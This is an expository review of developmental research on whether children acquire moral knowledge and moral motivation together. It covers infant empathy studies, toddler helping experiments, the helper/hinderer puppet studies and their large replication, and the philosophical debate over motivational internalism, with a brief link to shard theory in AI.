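# Do children acquire moral concepts and moral motivation together? The developmental evidence and its bearing on trained networks

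## What it means to acquire moral concepts and moral motivation together

Moral development is the process by which children come to tell right from wrong and to act on the difference. They learn that hurting, stealing and unfair sharing are wrong, and why. They also come to care about this enough for it to govern what they do. Most adults have both the knowledge and the motivation, but psychologists disagree about whether children acquire them together or one after the other.

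Suppose an adult at a playground asks a four-year-old girl whether it is all right to push another child off the swing. She says no, because it hurts, and adds that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Ten minutes later, she wants the swing and pushes off the boy who is using it.

A four-year-old who can state a rule but breaks it to get the swing may do so for several reasons. She may have picked up the right sentences from adults without much of a concept behind them. She may think the rule binds other children but not her. She may know it binds her and not care, or care less than she wants the swing. Or she may care quite a lot but be unable, at her age, to stop herself. These cases look the same to an observer, and only the child who knows the rule binds her and doesn't care is a clear case of knowledge without motivation.

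Experiments can distinguish between some of these possibilities. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) gave 102 children aged three to eight four scented stickers each. At every age, children said that they themselves should give half to another child, so they applied the rule to themselves. But those given a real choice did not share equally until age seven or eight. Scores on two self-control games (in one, the child has to say "night" on seeing a picture of the sun) did not explain the change with age. In a second study, three- to six-year-olds correctly predicted that they would favour themselves, which suggests that they weren't planning to share and then giving in at the last moment. Smith and colleagues conclude that the norm carries more weight with children as they get older. That seems right for stickers, but it may not extend to acts like shoving a boy off a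 swing, which is much more serious than keeping stickers that the children had been told were their own.

### The terms

Moral knowledge is knowing that an act is wrong and being able to say why. It includes the concepts of harm, fairness and obligation. A child shows it when she says that taking a classmate's lunch is wrong because he'll go hungry, and that it would be wrong even in a school with no rule against it. Her second point separates morality from customs such as putting up your hand before you speak. By three or four, according to *The emergence of human prosociality*, children reliably treat moral breaches as more serious than breaches of custom and as less dependent on what an authority says.

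Moral motivation is being moved to act on a moral judgement, even to one's own disadvantage. For example, a boy has it if he admits to breaking a vase when his sister would otherwise have been blamed. Malti, Gummerum and colleagues (2009), in *Children’s Moral Motivation, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, define it similarly, as a readiness to follow a rule that one understands to be valid, even when one wants something else. They add that a four-year-old can understand such a rule without feeling bound by it.

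By this definition, moral motivation requires moral knowledge, because nobody can act on a judgement she hasn't made. This is true as a matter of meaning, so no experiment could show otherwise. The open question is whether a child can have moral knowledge, or acquire it, without the motivation.

Minnameier (2020), in *Explaining Happy Victimizing in Adulthood*, thinks moral judgement and motivation are harder to separate. He argues that a person needs some criterion to put a moral ideal ahead of a private wish, and that applying a criterion is already judging. He adds that a motive is moral because of the reason behind it. He would therefore include motivation in a fuller account of judgement. This is a fair objection to treating motivation as a separate ingredient that works without reasons. The playground problem remains, though, because a girl who judges that pushing is wrong may or may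 not hold back because of that judgement, whatever one calls the difference.

Empathy covers several responses, all of which can occur when a boy at nursery falls over and cries. A girl sees him and her own eyes fill with tears. This is affective empathy, feeling something in response to another's emotion. Her friend works out that he is more embarrassed than hurt, which is cognitive empathy. Skilled bullies also rely on this ability. A third child wants him to feel better and goes over to him. This is empathic concern, a feeling for someone in distress that is directed at that person's welfare. A fourth child gets so upset that she runs to her own mother for comfort. Psychologists call this reaction personal distress.

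Prosocial behaviour is helping, sharing or comforting, whatever the motive. A boy who hands over his truck because his father is watching behaves prosocially, and so does one who can't bear to see his friend go without. Neither needs to be thinking about right and wrong. Malti and colleagues found signs that different motives can lead to prosocial behaviour in a sample of 1,273 Swiss six-year-olds. Empathic concern (which they call sympathy) and moral motivation were each associated with more prosocial behaviour, and the association with concern was strongest among children whose moral motivation was low. The measures were indirect, since mothers and kindergarten teachers rated the behaviour, and the score for motivation came from what the children said they would feel after stealing chocolate or refusing to share a pencil, and why.

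The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska uses "conscience" to mean a child's inner guidance system. Kochanska and Aksan (2004) discuss moral emotion, moral conduct and moral cognition as its components. For example, a boy left alone with a toy that his mother has told him not to touch doesn't touch it, would feel bad if he did, and can say why he shouldn't. Kochanska and Aksan describe a shift among researchers towards treating these components as one coherent system. A study may find a kind of coherence in that children who feel more guilt also tend to keep more rules, but this leaves open whether a particular child could have one without the other.

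### Four senses of "together"

Joint timing means that moral knowledge and moral motivation appear at the same age. Psychologists disagree about whether they do. DIPF's *Moral Development in Childhood and Adolescence*, a project summary from a German institute for educational research, describes a two-step process in which knowledge comes first. According to *Why be moral?*, the common understanding in current research is that young children already act morally because they care about others and want to do what they consider right.

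Shared experience means that the same episodes teach a child both moral concepts and moral motivation. For example, when a girl pushes a boy and he howls, she learns from that one event that pushing hurts and comes to dislike doing it.

Dependence in learning means that a child can't acquire either moral concepts or moral motivation normally without the other. On this view, a child who was never bothered by anyone's crying might never properly grasp why hitting is worse than talking out of turn.

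Inseparability concerns the finished product. Once a person has acquired both, neither can be present without the other.

Children can learn two things at the same age without learning them from the same experiences, and vice versa. Babies take their first steps and say their first words at roughly the same age, but nobody thinks that walking teaches them to talk. A child could likewise acquire moral knowledge and motivation in the same year from different experiences, learning the rules from a nursery teacher and coming to care about others through life with a baby brother. The same experiences might also teach both at very different speeds. A child might learn that pushing hurts after seeing three playmates cry, but need three hundred such episodes to develop a settled reluctance to push. Knowledge and motivation would then appear years apart even though the child learned both from the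 same episodes, so the sticker results are not evidence against shared experience.

A child can learn something and acquire a motivation from the same experience without one depending on the other. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns that stoves are hot and becomes afraid of them, but her father could have told her they were hot without making her afraid.

One ability can depend on another to develop without being inseparable from it afterwards. A child needs to hear to learn to talk in the usual way, but an adult who goes deaf can still talk. Similarly, a child might need feeling to acquire the concept of wrongness, but keep the concept if the feeling is later lost. Dependence also fits slightly awkwardly with joint timing, since a prerequisite usually comes first. Inseparability could hold even where the other senses of "together" fail. A girl might learn the rules from her teacher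 at three and begin to care about them at seven because of a friendship, and from then on be unable to lose either the knowledge or the caring without losing both.

| Sense | A finding that would count for it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint timing | Children pass well-matched tests of knowledge and of costly action at about the same age | Knowledge comes years before costly action, and weak self-control doesn't explain the delay |
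| Shared experience | Seeing a victim's distress changes both what children know and what they will do | Knowledge and motivation grow out of different episodes, and lessons that improve one leave the other alone |
| Dependence in learning | Children who lack concern for others from early on never acquire normal moral concepts | Such children learn to tell harm from custom and can explain the difference |
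| Inseparability | Whenever people lose moral motivation, their moral knowledge goes too | Someone keeps full moral knowledge and has no moral motivation at all |

The comparison depends on the tests of judgement and conduct being well-matched in difficulty. Giving up stickers is harder than saying that one should share, so a child may pass the judgement test first for that reason alone. Minnameier also points to a good deal of cheating among adults who feel happy about it, though they presumably know it is wrong. Some of the gap between judgement and conduct may therefore have little to do with age.

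### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

Philosophers have long argued over whether moral judgment can be separated from motivation. Motivational internalism is the thesis that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved, at least a little, to avoid it. Externalists deny that the link is necessary. They accept that most people who think stealing is wrong feel some pull against it, but they attribute that pull to a further desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral, which those people might have lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes that such a desire could still rest on deep features of human nature.

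A well-known argument for internalism, from the philosopher Michael Smith, uses the example of a woman who pickets an abortion clinic but is gradually persuaded that abortion is permissible. Everyone expects her to stop picketing. An internalist can say that the new motivation comes with the new judgement. An externalist has to add a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person, because he thinks a good person cares directly about things like her friends' welfare. Sigrun Svavarsdottir, an externalist, replies that a good person can care both about doing right and about her friends directly. A general wish to be moral may first lead someone to help, and the desire to help may then become independent of that wish. Her point is about adults, but a child could plausibly go through the same sequence.

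Much of the dispute is about the amoralist, an imagined person who makes moral judgements competently but isn't motivated by them at all. Internalists say there can be no such person. They think anyone who seems to be one either lacks the concepts or is insincere, like a criminal who tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" only to get a shorter sentence. Externalists answer that we can easily imagine an amoralist, and that milder cases exist, such as someone who works for the poor for twenty years and then decides she has done enough, while still believing she ought to continue. In response, some internalists have weakened their claim. They say the link between judgement and motivation holds only in people who are practically rational, or that it depends on a person's earlier judgements or those of her community. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational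 just means wanting to do what one judges best, the first version is true by definition and of little interest.

That objection matters for research on children too. Suppose a psychologist counts a judgement as moral only if motivation comes with it. Then the girl at the swing who knows and doesn't care turns out not to know, and so does every other child who might have been a counterexample. The definition rules out knowledge before motivation, whatever children are actually like. A lax definition would bias the result the other way, since if reciting "pushing is wrong" counts as knowledge, anyone who can repeat the words has it, whether or not they care. It makes more sense to credit children with knowledge when they can tell harm from custom, give reasons and handle new cases, and then to look for motivation separately. An internalist can still decline to apply the word "moral" to a child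 who meets these criteria and doesn't care, but whether there are such children remains an empirical question.

Ordinary speakers lean towards internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which most people said that a marijuana smoker who feels no guilt, and thinks no worse of other smokers, doesn't really believe that smoking it is wrong, even if he says it is. This is good evidence about how people use the word "believe", but much weaker evidence about how minds can work.

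Internalists require only *some* motivation, which a stronger desire can defeat, so the girl who pushes has not refuted them. Refuting them would require showing that she felt no reluctance at all. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, raises a question that is easier to study empirically, namely whether desires must always come before beliefs about what one ought to do. Studying children is an obvious way to investigate it.

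The question has also come up in debates about artificial intelligence because of shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* summarises the account. Shard theorists claim that people's values and their knowledge of the world form from the same experiences. The AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) presents the theory as stressing what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime, so the evidence on children bears on the human side of that comparison.

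### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can observe when infants first become distressed at another's crying or try to help, but they can't tell from this why a one-year-old helps, and a baby can't explain what she thinks is wrong. Experiments are better for identifying causes because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, though the stakes are usually small, such as a sticker.

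Interviews give the most direct access to moral knowledge. They also revealed the happy victimizer pattern, in which a child judges an act wrong and expects the person who did it to feel good. But what a child says she would feel is weak evidence of what would motivate her. *What develops in moral identities?* recounts how critics of Lawrence Kohlberg, who proposed a theory of stages in moral judgement, have repeatedly complained that moral action is hard to predict from moral judgement.

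Following the same children for years can establish what comes first. In *Guilt in young children*, for instance, children who displayed more guilt were less likely to break rules at 56 months. The researchers think guilt held the children back, and it may have. But fearful children also showed more guilt, and a fearful child might keep the rules without caring about anyone.

Twin and adoption studies help separate genetic from environmental influences, and they can show whether the same influences affect two traits. But they examine only differences between children. If every child needs a certain experience to learn right from wrong, and every child in the sample has had it, these studies can't detect its effect.

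Cases of early brain injury and atypical development, including psychopathy, are the closest we can get to removing either moral concepts or moral motivation and observing what happens to the other. They bear most directly on whether learning one depends on the other and whether the two are inseparable. But the impairment is rarely confined to one of them, and it is always possible to dispute whether the moral knowledge that remains is genuine.

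Models of learning can show that a single experience could teach both a fact and a value. Determining whether children do learn that way requires data from them.

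## Observing infants: distress, concern and early helping

A newborn often cries when she hears another newborn cry, more than she does at other sounds that are just as loud and unpleasant. By eighteen months, she may stop playing when her mother bangs a finger, look worried and go over to pat her. Psychologists disagree about when this concern begins. Some think a baby can feel concern for her mother within months of birth, while others think she must first understand that her mother is a separate person with feelings of her own.

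### Hoffman's stages

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman developed the second view in the most detail. He held that other people's distress upsets children from birth, and that this reaction turns into concern as children come to understand whose distress it is.

At first distress is only contagious, and a newborn who hears another baby cry will cry too, with no idea that there are two babies. Towards the end of her first year she still can't reliably tell another child's distress from her own, so when a friend falls over she may put her thumb in her mouth and bury her head in her mother's lap, as if she had fallen herself. Early in the second year she realises that the friend is the one who is upset, but she assumes that whatever comforts her will comfort him. She might fetch her own mother for him even though his is in the room. Later that year she understands that his feelings and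 needs may differ from hers, and brings him his own teddy bear. Hoffman thinks she feels true concern for someone distinct from herself only at this last stage.

Researchers usually test for the understanding that Hoffman required by checking whether a child recognises herself in a mirror, which toddlers begin to do around the middle of the second year. If he was right, a child can't feel concern for other people until she knows that they are separate from her. But she could know this without having any idea of right and wrong.

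The theory also affected which ages researchers studied. *Caring babies* (Davidov, Paz and colleagues, 2021) points out that studies of early concern typically began in the second year, because nobody expected to find any before then. For a long time, evidence of concern in younger babies was lacking partly because few studies had looked for it.

### Looking for concern in the first year

Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler (2011), in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, started earlier, following 37 infants in overlapping age groups that together covered the whole period. Developmental Science's *Is Empathy Learned--or Are We Born with It?* (2012) describes the home visits. The mother pretended to hit her finger with a toy hammer and acted upset for a minute, without looking at her child to avoid inviting a response. She also pretended to bump her knee, and the infant watched a one-minute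 video of another baby crying.

The infants showed modest concern before their first birthday and made some effort to work out what was wrong. Both responses increased gradually afterwards, with no jump in the second year. Few infants became upset themselves. Those who showed more concern and more effort to understand at 10 months also did more to help or comfort in the second year. But the sample was small, with only 37 infants. The researchers also had no comparison scene, and a baby whose mother ignores her for a minute may well look worried about herself rather than her mother.

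Davidov, Roth-Hanania and colleagues dealt with both problems in a larger study, visiting 165 Israeli infants at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. An experimenter sat down in front of the infant, pretended to hurt her own knee, and acted out pain for a minute, intensely for the first half and more quietly for the second. The mother did the same, pretending to hurt her finger with a pounding toy. The infant also watched a 50-second video of a crying baby. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a school science textbook, again without looking at her child, and the infant watched a video of a baby babbling.

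Coders then rated the recordings on several scales from 0 to 3:

- **Concern** required a change in the infant's face while she looked at the victim, such as a sober expression, a furrowed brow or a downturned mouth. A slight and fairly brief change scored 1. A score of 3 needed an intense and lasting look of sympathy or sadness, which often came with sympathetic sounds or with leaning towards the victim.
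- **Inquiry** covered attempts to find out what had happened, for example looking back and forth between the mother's face and her finger, or making a sound with a questioning tone. Researchers use it as a sign of cognitive empathy in children who can't yet talk.
- **Self-distress**, another name for personal distress, ran from fussing or a fearful face (1) through whimpering (2) to full crying (3).

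At 3 months, average concern was 0.64 in the distress scenes and 0.25 in the neutral ones. At 6 months, it was 1.02 and 0.27. Self-distress was low and no higher in the distress scenes than in the neutral ones. This counts against Hoffman's theory, which predicts that babies of this age will mainly show self-distress. The coders could hear the crying on the recordings, which might have influenced their ratings, so Davidov and colleagues had someone rate a sample of the 6-month videos with the sound off, without knowing what the infant was watching. Concern was still higher in the distress scenes.

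Concern rose only to 1.29 by 18 months. Helping and comforting increased much more, from no infants at 3 or 6 months to 14% at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. Davidov and colleagues conclude that concern comes first and that infants take another year or so to learn how to act on it, or to become physically able to. They think that to feel concern, a baby needs only a basic, implicit sense of being separate from others, which even newborns seem to have.

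However, 69% of the 3-month-olds smiled during at least one of the distress scenes. Davidov and colleagues don't interpret this as callousness, because infants who smiled showed no less concern than the others, and many seemed to be trying to get a friendly response from the victim. They may be right, but the smiling shows how hard it is to read a three-month-old's face.

### What early concern predicts

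Differences between infants in concern were fairly stable. Those who showed more concern at one age tended to show more at every other age, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.51. The correlation between 3 and 18 months was 0.29, so a baby's early score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation fifteen months later. That is impressive for a few minutes of observation at 3 months, but too weak to predict which infants will become kind toddlers. Inquiry was less stable, and self-distress was hardly stable at all. Helping at 12 months barely predicted helping at 18 months.

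Concern at 6 months predicted helping at 18 months. Each extra point on the concern scale was associated with nearly three times the odds of trying to help, although a full point was a big difference at an age when the average score was about 1. At 3 months, inquiry predicted later helping but concern did not. In the main analysis, nothing measured at 12 months predicted helping, which is odd because one would expect later scores to be better predictors. The link between early concern and later helping is probably real, but the details may not replicate in another sample.

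Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental trajectories of empathic concern in infancy*, followed the same children to 36 months and grouped them by how their concern had changed up to 18 months. Some started high and rose further, some started low and rose a lot, and some started low and stayed there. In a very small fourth group, concern declined. At 36 months, the children who had started high still showed the most concern. Both they and the children who had risen from a low start knew more about emotions than those who had stayed low. The children who had risen from a low start also got on better with their peers than those who had stayed low.

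This is the closest the infant studies come to connecting early feeling with later knowledge. A baby who cares about other people's distress may pay more attention to it and so learn more about emotions. But an attentive parent or an easy temperament could also produce both the concern and the knowledge. The knowledge is also about feelings, and a three-year-old who knows that a boy is sad because someone took his ball may have no opinion on whether taking it was wrong.

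### The Munich study

Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, reach a different conclusion about when concern begins. They observed 127 infants in Munich at 6 months and 97 of them again at 18 months. About half the sample also visited at 10 months and the other half at 14. They used the same coding scheme as Davidov's group but objected to the comparison scenes, in which a mother read a textbook. Someone crying out in pain is louder and more sudden than that, and an infant might furrow her brow at anything surprising. So in the Munich comparison scene, the experimenter pretended to read a funny book and laughed out loud for a minute.

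At 6 months the infants scored 0.32 for concern when the experimenter seemed to be in pain and 0.15 when she laughed, a small but statistically significant difference. It hadn't grown by 10 months, but it grew after that, and adding up the estimated changes gives scores of about 1.2 for pain and less than 0.1 for laughter at 18 months. The infants' curiosity about the two scenes, scored as inquiry, didn't differ at 6 months, and at 10 months they were more curious about the laughter. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the early responses are precursors of true concern, which emerges in the second year, by about 14 to 18 months.

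Since both groups used the same scale, their results can go side by side.

| | Davidov and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison scenes | Mother reading aloud, baby babbling on video | Experimenter laughing |
| Concern for the experimenter at 6 months | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| Concern for the experimenter at 18 months | 1.33 | About 1.2 |
| Concern and self-distress in young infants | Unrelated, or more of one with less of the other | More of one with more of the other at 6 months |
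| Same infants concerned for mother and experimenter? | Yes, moderately, from 3 months | Only at 18 months |

The data differ most at the youngest ages. The two groups of infants scored nearly the same at 18 months, but at 6 months the Israeli infants scored more than three times as high as the German ones in scenes meant to be similar. Part of the gap may come from how the research teams applied the scale. Davidov's coders could give half a point for a fleeting expression, while Paulus and colleagues describe a scale of whole points and gave no credit for concern when an infant was also crying for herself. The staging may also have mattered, because the Munich experimenter pretended to hurt her foot about two metres away, while the Israeli one sat right in front of the infant.

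The two groups also disagree about what to call a slight response. When a six-month-old's face turns sober at the sight of someone in pain, Davidov and colleagues count this as weak concern. Paulus and colleagues want a clearer sign, because a sober face could equally express surprise or contagion. More data could show which of these states a sober face usually goes with, but it will not settle how much evidence to require before calling a response concern.

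The laughing scene makes it unlikely that 18-month-olds look worried at just any loud, emotional event. But a baby who has caught someone else's distress would also look sad at crying and not at laughter, so comparing the two scenes can't distinguish contagion from concern at any age. A better clue is whether the babies who look concerned are also upset themselves. In Munich, babies who looked concerned at 6 months tended to be upset too, which suggests contagion, but in Israel they didn't. The two sets of results conflict on the point that matters most for Hoffman's theory.

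They conflict less about stages. Paulus and colleagues also found gradual growth, and only weak support for the idea that a child must recognise herself before she can show concern for others. They put a dot of lipstick on each child's nose at 18 months and stood her in front of a mirror, and 45% of those tested touched their noses. These children showed slightly more concern for their mothers than the others did, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and they showed no more concern for the experimenter. If self-recognition were strictly necessary, the children who failed the test should have shown no concern for anyone.

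In a similar experiment, Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2025), in *Early empathy development*, observed 44 infants from villages in Uganda and 49 from in and around York, in England, at 9 and 18 months. In the comparison scene, an adult had the same pretend injury but didn't react to it. In both places some infants already showed facial concern at 9 months, and some had begun to comfort the adult, which the researchers hadn't expected so early. Vreden and colleagues regard comforting as a clearer sign than a facial expression that an infant understands what someone needs. If so, these results are hard to reconcile with a theory that concern begins in the second year. Davidov, Roth-Hanania and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy development from birth to three*, say that researchers still debate when it begins. It seems safe to say that 6-month-olds respond differently to someone's pain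 than to reading or laughter, though most respond only slightly, and that many 18-month-olds are plainly concerned.

### How parents affect concern

Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues (2025), in *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?*, returned to the Israeli sample and separated three things that earlier studies had often combined: how mothers responded when their babies were upset, how they responded to the babies' signals at calmer times, and how much affection they showed at those calmer times. When the researchers considered all three together, only the response to distress predicted later concern, even after they allowed for how much concern the baby already showed.

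This finding is more specific than "warm parents have kind children". A baby who is comforted when she cries goes through the same sequence hundreds of times: someone is upset, someone else comes, and things get better. She could learn from this what normally follows distress. The comfort could also calm her enough that other people's crying doesn't overwhelm her. If so, the same experiences would contribute to both her understanding and her feeling, as the shared-experience account requires. The study didn't test this explanation.

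Genes might also explain some of the link between mothers' responsiveness and infants' empathy. In *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy*, mothers who scored higher on empathy tended to be more responsive. Such mothers might pass on an empathic disposition genetically as well as respond quickly. Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues report in *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* that both genes and environment contribute to differences in young twins' empathy.

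In the Munich study, mothers' sensitivity predicted how much infants' concern for the experimenter grew between 10 and 14 months, but not how much their concern for the mother grew. Among infants who were easily upset, those with more sensitive mothers gained less concern between 14 and 18 months. Medical Xpress' *Psychologists determine concern for others emerges during second year of life* presents the study as showing that concern "is not innate" and that children acquire it socially. That goes well beyond the evidence, because care can affect how fast a capacity grows even if every normal infant is born with the beginnings of it.

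### Early helping and its motives

Toddlers may find it harder to comfort someone than to give practical help. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, 2006) reports an experiment with 24 infants aged 18 months. An adult they barely knew had small difficulties, such as dropping a clothes peg and being unable to reach it, or walking into a cupboard door with his arms full of magazines. In matching scenes he didn't need help; for example, he threw the peg down on purpose. In six of the ten situations, the infants helped more often when he needed help than when he didn't. Nearly all of them helped at least once, though they got no reward or praise.

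To help in this way, a toddler has to understand what the man is trying to do and want to do something about it. She doesn't need to feel sorry for him, let alone think that she ought to help. Three young chimpanzees also handed over things that a person was reaching for, and few people would say that chimpanzees have a concept of obligation. A toddler may help simply because she likes joining in with adults or seeing an action completed.

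In a later experiment, reported in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tried to narrow down the motive for helping. Some children received a small toy each time they helped, some received praise, and some received nothing. Once the toys stopped, the children who had been getting them helped less than the others. The researchers infer that the children had wanted to help for its own sake and that the rewards weakened this motive. The result counts against the idea that toddlers help only for what they can get, since those who never got anything kept helping. But the drop may have occurred because children who had come to expect a toy lost interest when they didn't get one.

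Another way to study motive is to watch how a child reacts when someone else does the helping. A child who wants credit, or the fun of taking part, should be dissatisfied. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello tried this with two-year-olds in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, published in 2012. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal. An adult needed an object, and either the child helped, another adult helped while the child had to stay put, or nobody helped. The children's pupils stayed wider when nobody helped. They shrank about equally whether the child or the other adult helped, so the children didn't seem to care who had done it.

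This is probably the best evidence that two-year-olds care about the outcome for the other person. It isn't conclusive, because pupil size indicates how aroused a child is, but not why. An unfinished task might bother her the way a crooked picture bothers some adults, even if nobody else minds. Even a child who wants the man to have his peg back may not think anyone has a duty to give it to him.

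Adults also encourage helping from the start. In *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017), Audun Dahl and colleagues gave simple helping tasks to infants aged 13 to 18 months and offered half of them encouragement and praise. Infants under 15 months helped about twice as often with this support, and kept helping more for several tasks after it stopped. The support made no difference to older infants. Praise therefore seems to matter most when infants are starting to help, and by 18 months, the age of the infants in Warneken and Tomasello's first experiment, most children have probably had a lot of it at home. A toddler who helps an unfamiliar adult without a reward may still have learned to help.

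Something similar may explain a result in the Israeli study. At 18 months, 37% of the children tried to help or comfort their mothers but only 10% did so for the experimenter, although they showed no more concern for their mothers. Davidov and colleagues suggest that toddlers are more at ease with their mothers, have had more practice with them, and have often received smiles and praise from them for helping. Because equal concern can lead to quite different amounts of help, how much a toddler helps is a poor measure of how much she cares.

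### Which senses of "together" observation can reach

Observation is most informative about timing, at least about whether feeling for other people and understanding them develop together. In the Israeli study, concern and inquiry were both present at 3 months, and infants who showed more of one showed more of the other at every age, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.62. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because an infant had to look at the victim to score for concern, and a three-month-old's inquiry consists mostly of looking at the victim. The Munich group found no correlation at 6 months, but found one of similar size from 10 months onwards when the mother was the victim. Davidov and colleagues also accept that inquiry shows that an infant is trying to understand, not how much she understands. *Head before heart*, a preprint, argues that cognitive empathy develops before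 affective empathy in the brain, though a reviewer objected to its claim that cognitive empathy doesn't require any grasp of what others think. The evidence so far suggests that feeling and understanding develop together from late in the first year, but it is less clear what happens earlier.

There is less evidence on shared experience. A mother's cry of pain can make an infant both worried and curious, but this doesn't show that the infant learns anything from it. Orlitsky's results fit the idea that being comforted both teaches infants something about distress and shapes their feelings, but nobody has yet measured what these infants learned. As for dependence, Hoffman's claim that concern requires self-recognition has little support. The weaker claim that concern requires some sense of other people as separate is hard to test, because newborns may already have that sense. Infant studies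 can't test inseparability, because it concerns people who have already acquired both moral knowledge and moral motivation.

None of these infants has shown any moral knowledge, and they had no opportunity to, because every victim had an accident. A baby who worries about her mother's hurt finger has nobody to blame for it, and she would presumably worry just as much if someone had hit it on purpose. To find out whether infants evaluate how people treat each other, researchers have to show them someone behaving well or badly, as in experiments where infants choose between a puppet that helps and one that hinders.

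## Experiments with infants and young children: preferring helpers, enforcing rules, sharing

In a hill experiment, an infant sits on her parent's lap and watches a wooden puppet with googly eyes try and fail to climb a steep slope. Sometimes a second puppet pushes it up to the top from below, and sometimes a third pushes it back down from above. The scenes repeat until the infant habituates, meaning her attention drops to a preset level. An experimenter then offers her the helper and the hinderer and sees which one she reaches for.

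Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants*, tested this with infants aged 6 and 10 months. All twelve 6-month-olds and 14 of the sixteen 10-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants preferred a helper to a neutral puppet and a neutral puppet to a hinderer, so infants seem both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers. In a control condition, the puppets pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, and infants showed no preference between the puppet that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down.

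### Why a reach looked like a moral sense

The infants had never met the puppets and had nothing at stake in how they treated each other. Goldman's *Origins of morality puppet show style* quotes the researchers' argument that the infants' choices therefore share a crucial feature with genuine moral judgements. HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quotes them as calling the capacity "universal and unlearned". The experiment can't support that claim, because by six months a baby's parents have fed her, picked her up and handed back her dropped toys thousands of times, so she has had many chances to learn what help is.

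The infants' only response was to choose one puppet over the other, so if they were making a judgement, it also moved them to act. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, builds this pairing into an evolutionary account. She argues that unrelated people can cooperate in groups only if they tend to make some sacrifices to help others, can recognise and dislike those who don't cooperate, and punish cheats or support their punishment. She treats recognising and disliking uncooperative people as a single requirement. Hamlin thinks the beginnings of all this appear too early for children to have learned them and form an innate moral core, so on her view children never go through a stage of knowing that hindering is bad without minding it.

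But reaching can't reveal a stage of evaluation without preference, even if there is one, because the method uses preference to measure evaluation. A baby who understood that the hinderer had spoiled the climber's plan, but didn't mind, would reach at random, and an experimenter would conclude that she hadn't understood. The 2007 experiment also measured how long infants looked when the climber later approached one of the other puppets. The 10-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, as if they had expected it to keep away. The 6-month-olds showed no such expectation, although they themselves preferred the helper. This hints that the preference comes before at least one kind of social understanding.

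The infant also gives up nothing by preferring the helper. A baby who picks the helpful puppet may simply be choosing the safer companion. Hamlin thinks the capacity evolved because it lets people cooperate selectively with those who will reciprocate, and a prudent person with no morals would want it too.

Later experiments suggested that infants' evaluations were more sophisticated. In one, 10-month-olds watched a puppet repeatedly choose one of two toys while two other puppets looked on. A barrier then blocked the first puppet from both toys. One onlooker lifted a door to give it access to its favourite, and the other lifted a door to the toy it had avoided. The infants strongly preferred the onlooker that gave access to the favourite, though both had performed the same physical action. When the other two puppets hadn't seen which toy the first one liked, the infants showed no preference.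 They seem to have taken into account what each puppet knew.

Some other results fit a moral reading less well. Infants as young as 5 months prefer a puppet that harms a hinderer to one that helps the hinderer. This could be an early sense that wrongdoers deserve punishment. But infants also prefer puppets that hinder a character unlike the infant, such as one that likes a different snack. Hamlin acknowledges that an enemy-of-my-enemy rule may explain both findings. Such a rule is useful for picking sides, but anyone who followed it would approve of much that most adults think is wrong.

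### The ManyBabies replication

In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues questioned the hill experiment, pointing out that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They suggested that infants simply liked whichever puppet went with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber gazed towards where it was trying to go, and concluded that the gaze mattered rather than the bouncing. If she is right, infants' preference for the helper can disappear when the climber's eyes point the wrong way. That would give defenders a possible explanation for any failed replication, but it would also mean that the original finding holds in a narrower range of conditions than it first appeared to.

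Other teams then had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, used a related show in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original study, 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen the helper. Two separate groups of experimenters failed to reproduce this result, though the first followed the published method as closely as it could. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of the 32 infants chose the helper.

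With samples this small, either side could attribute the other's results to chance. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together, tried to settle the question. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 37 laboratories on five continents, which used one standard procedure and a plan registered in advance. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Some infants watched puppets help and hinder a climber. The rest, in a nonsocial control condition, watched the puppets push an inanimate object up or down.

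In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In the control condition, 55.85% chose the puppet that had pushed the object up. The two figures did not differ reliably from 50% or from each other. If about half of the 567 infants were in the social condition, the margin of error for the helper figure is roughly plus or minus six percentage points. The true rate with this procedure could therefore be 55%, but it is very unlikely to be near the 93% found in 2007. The laboratories excluded a large share of the infants they tested, 44%, but this would explain the result only if the excluded infants tended to prefer the helper, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

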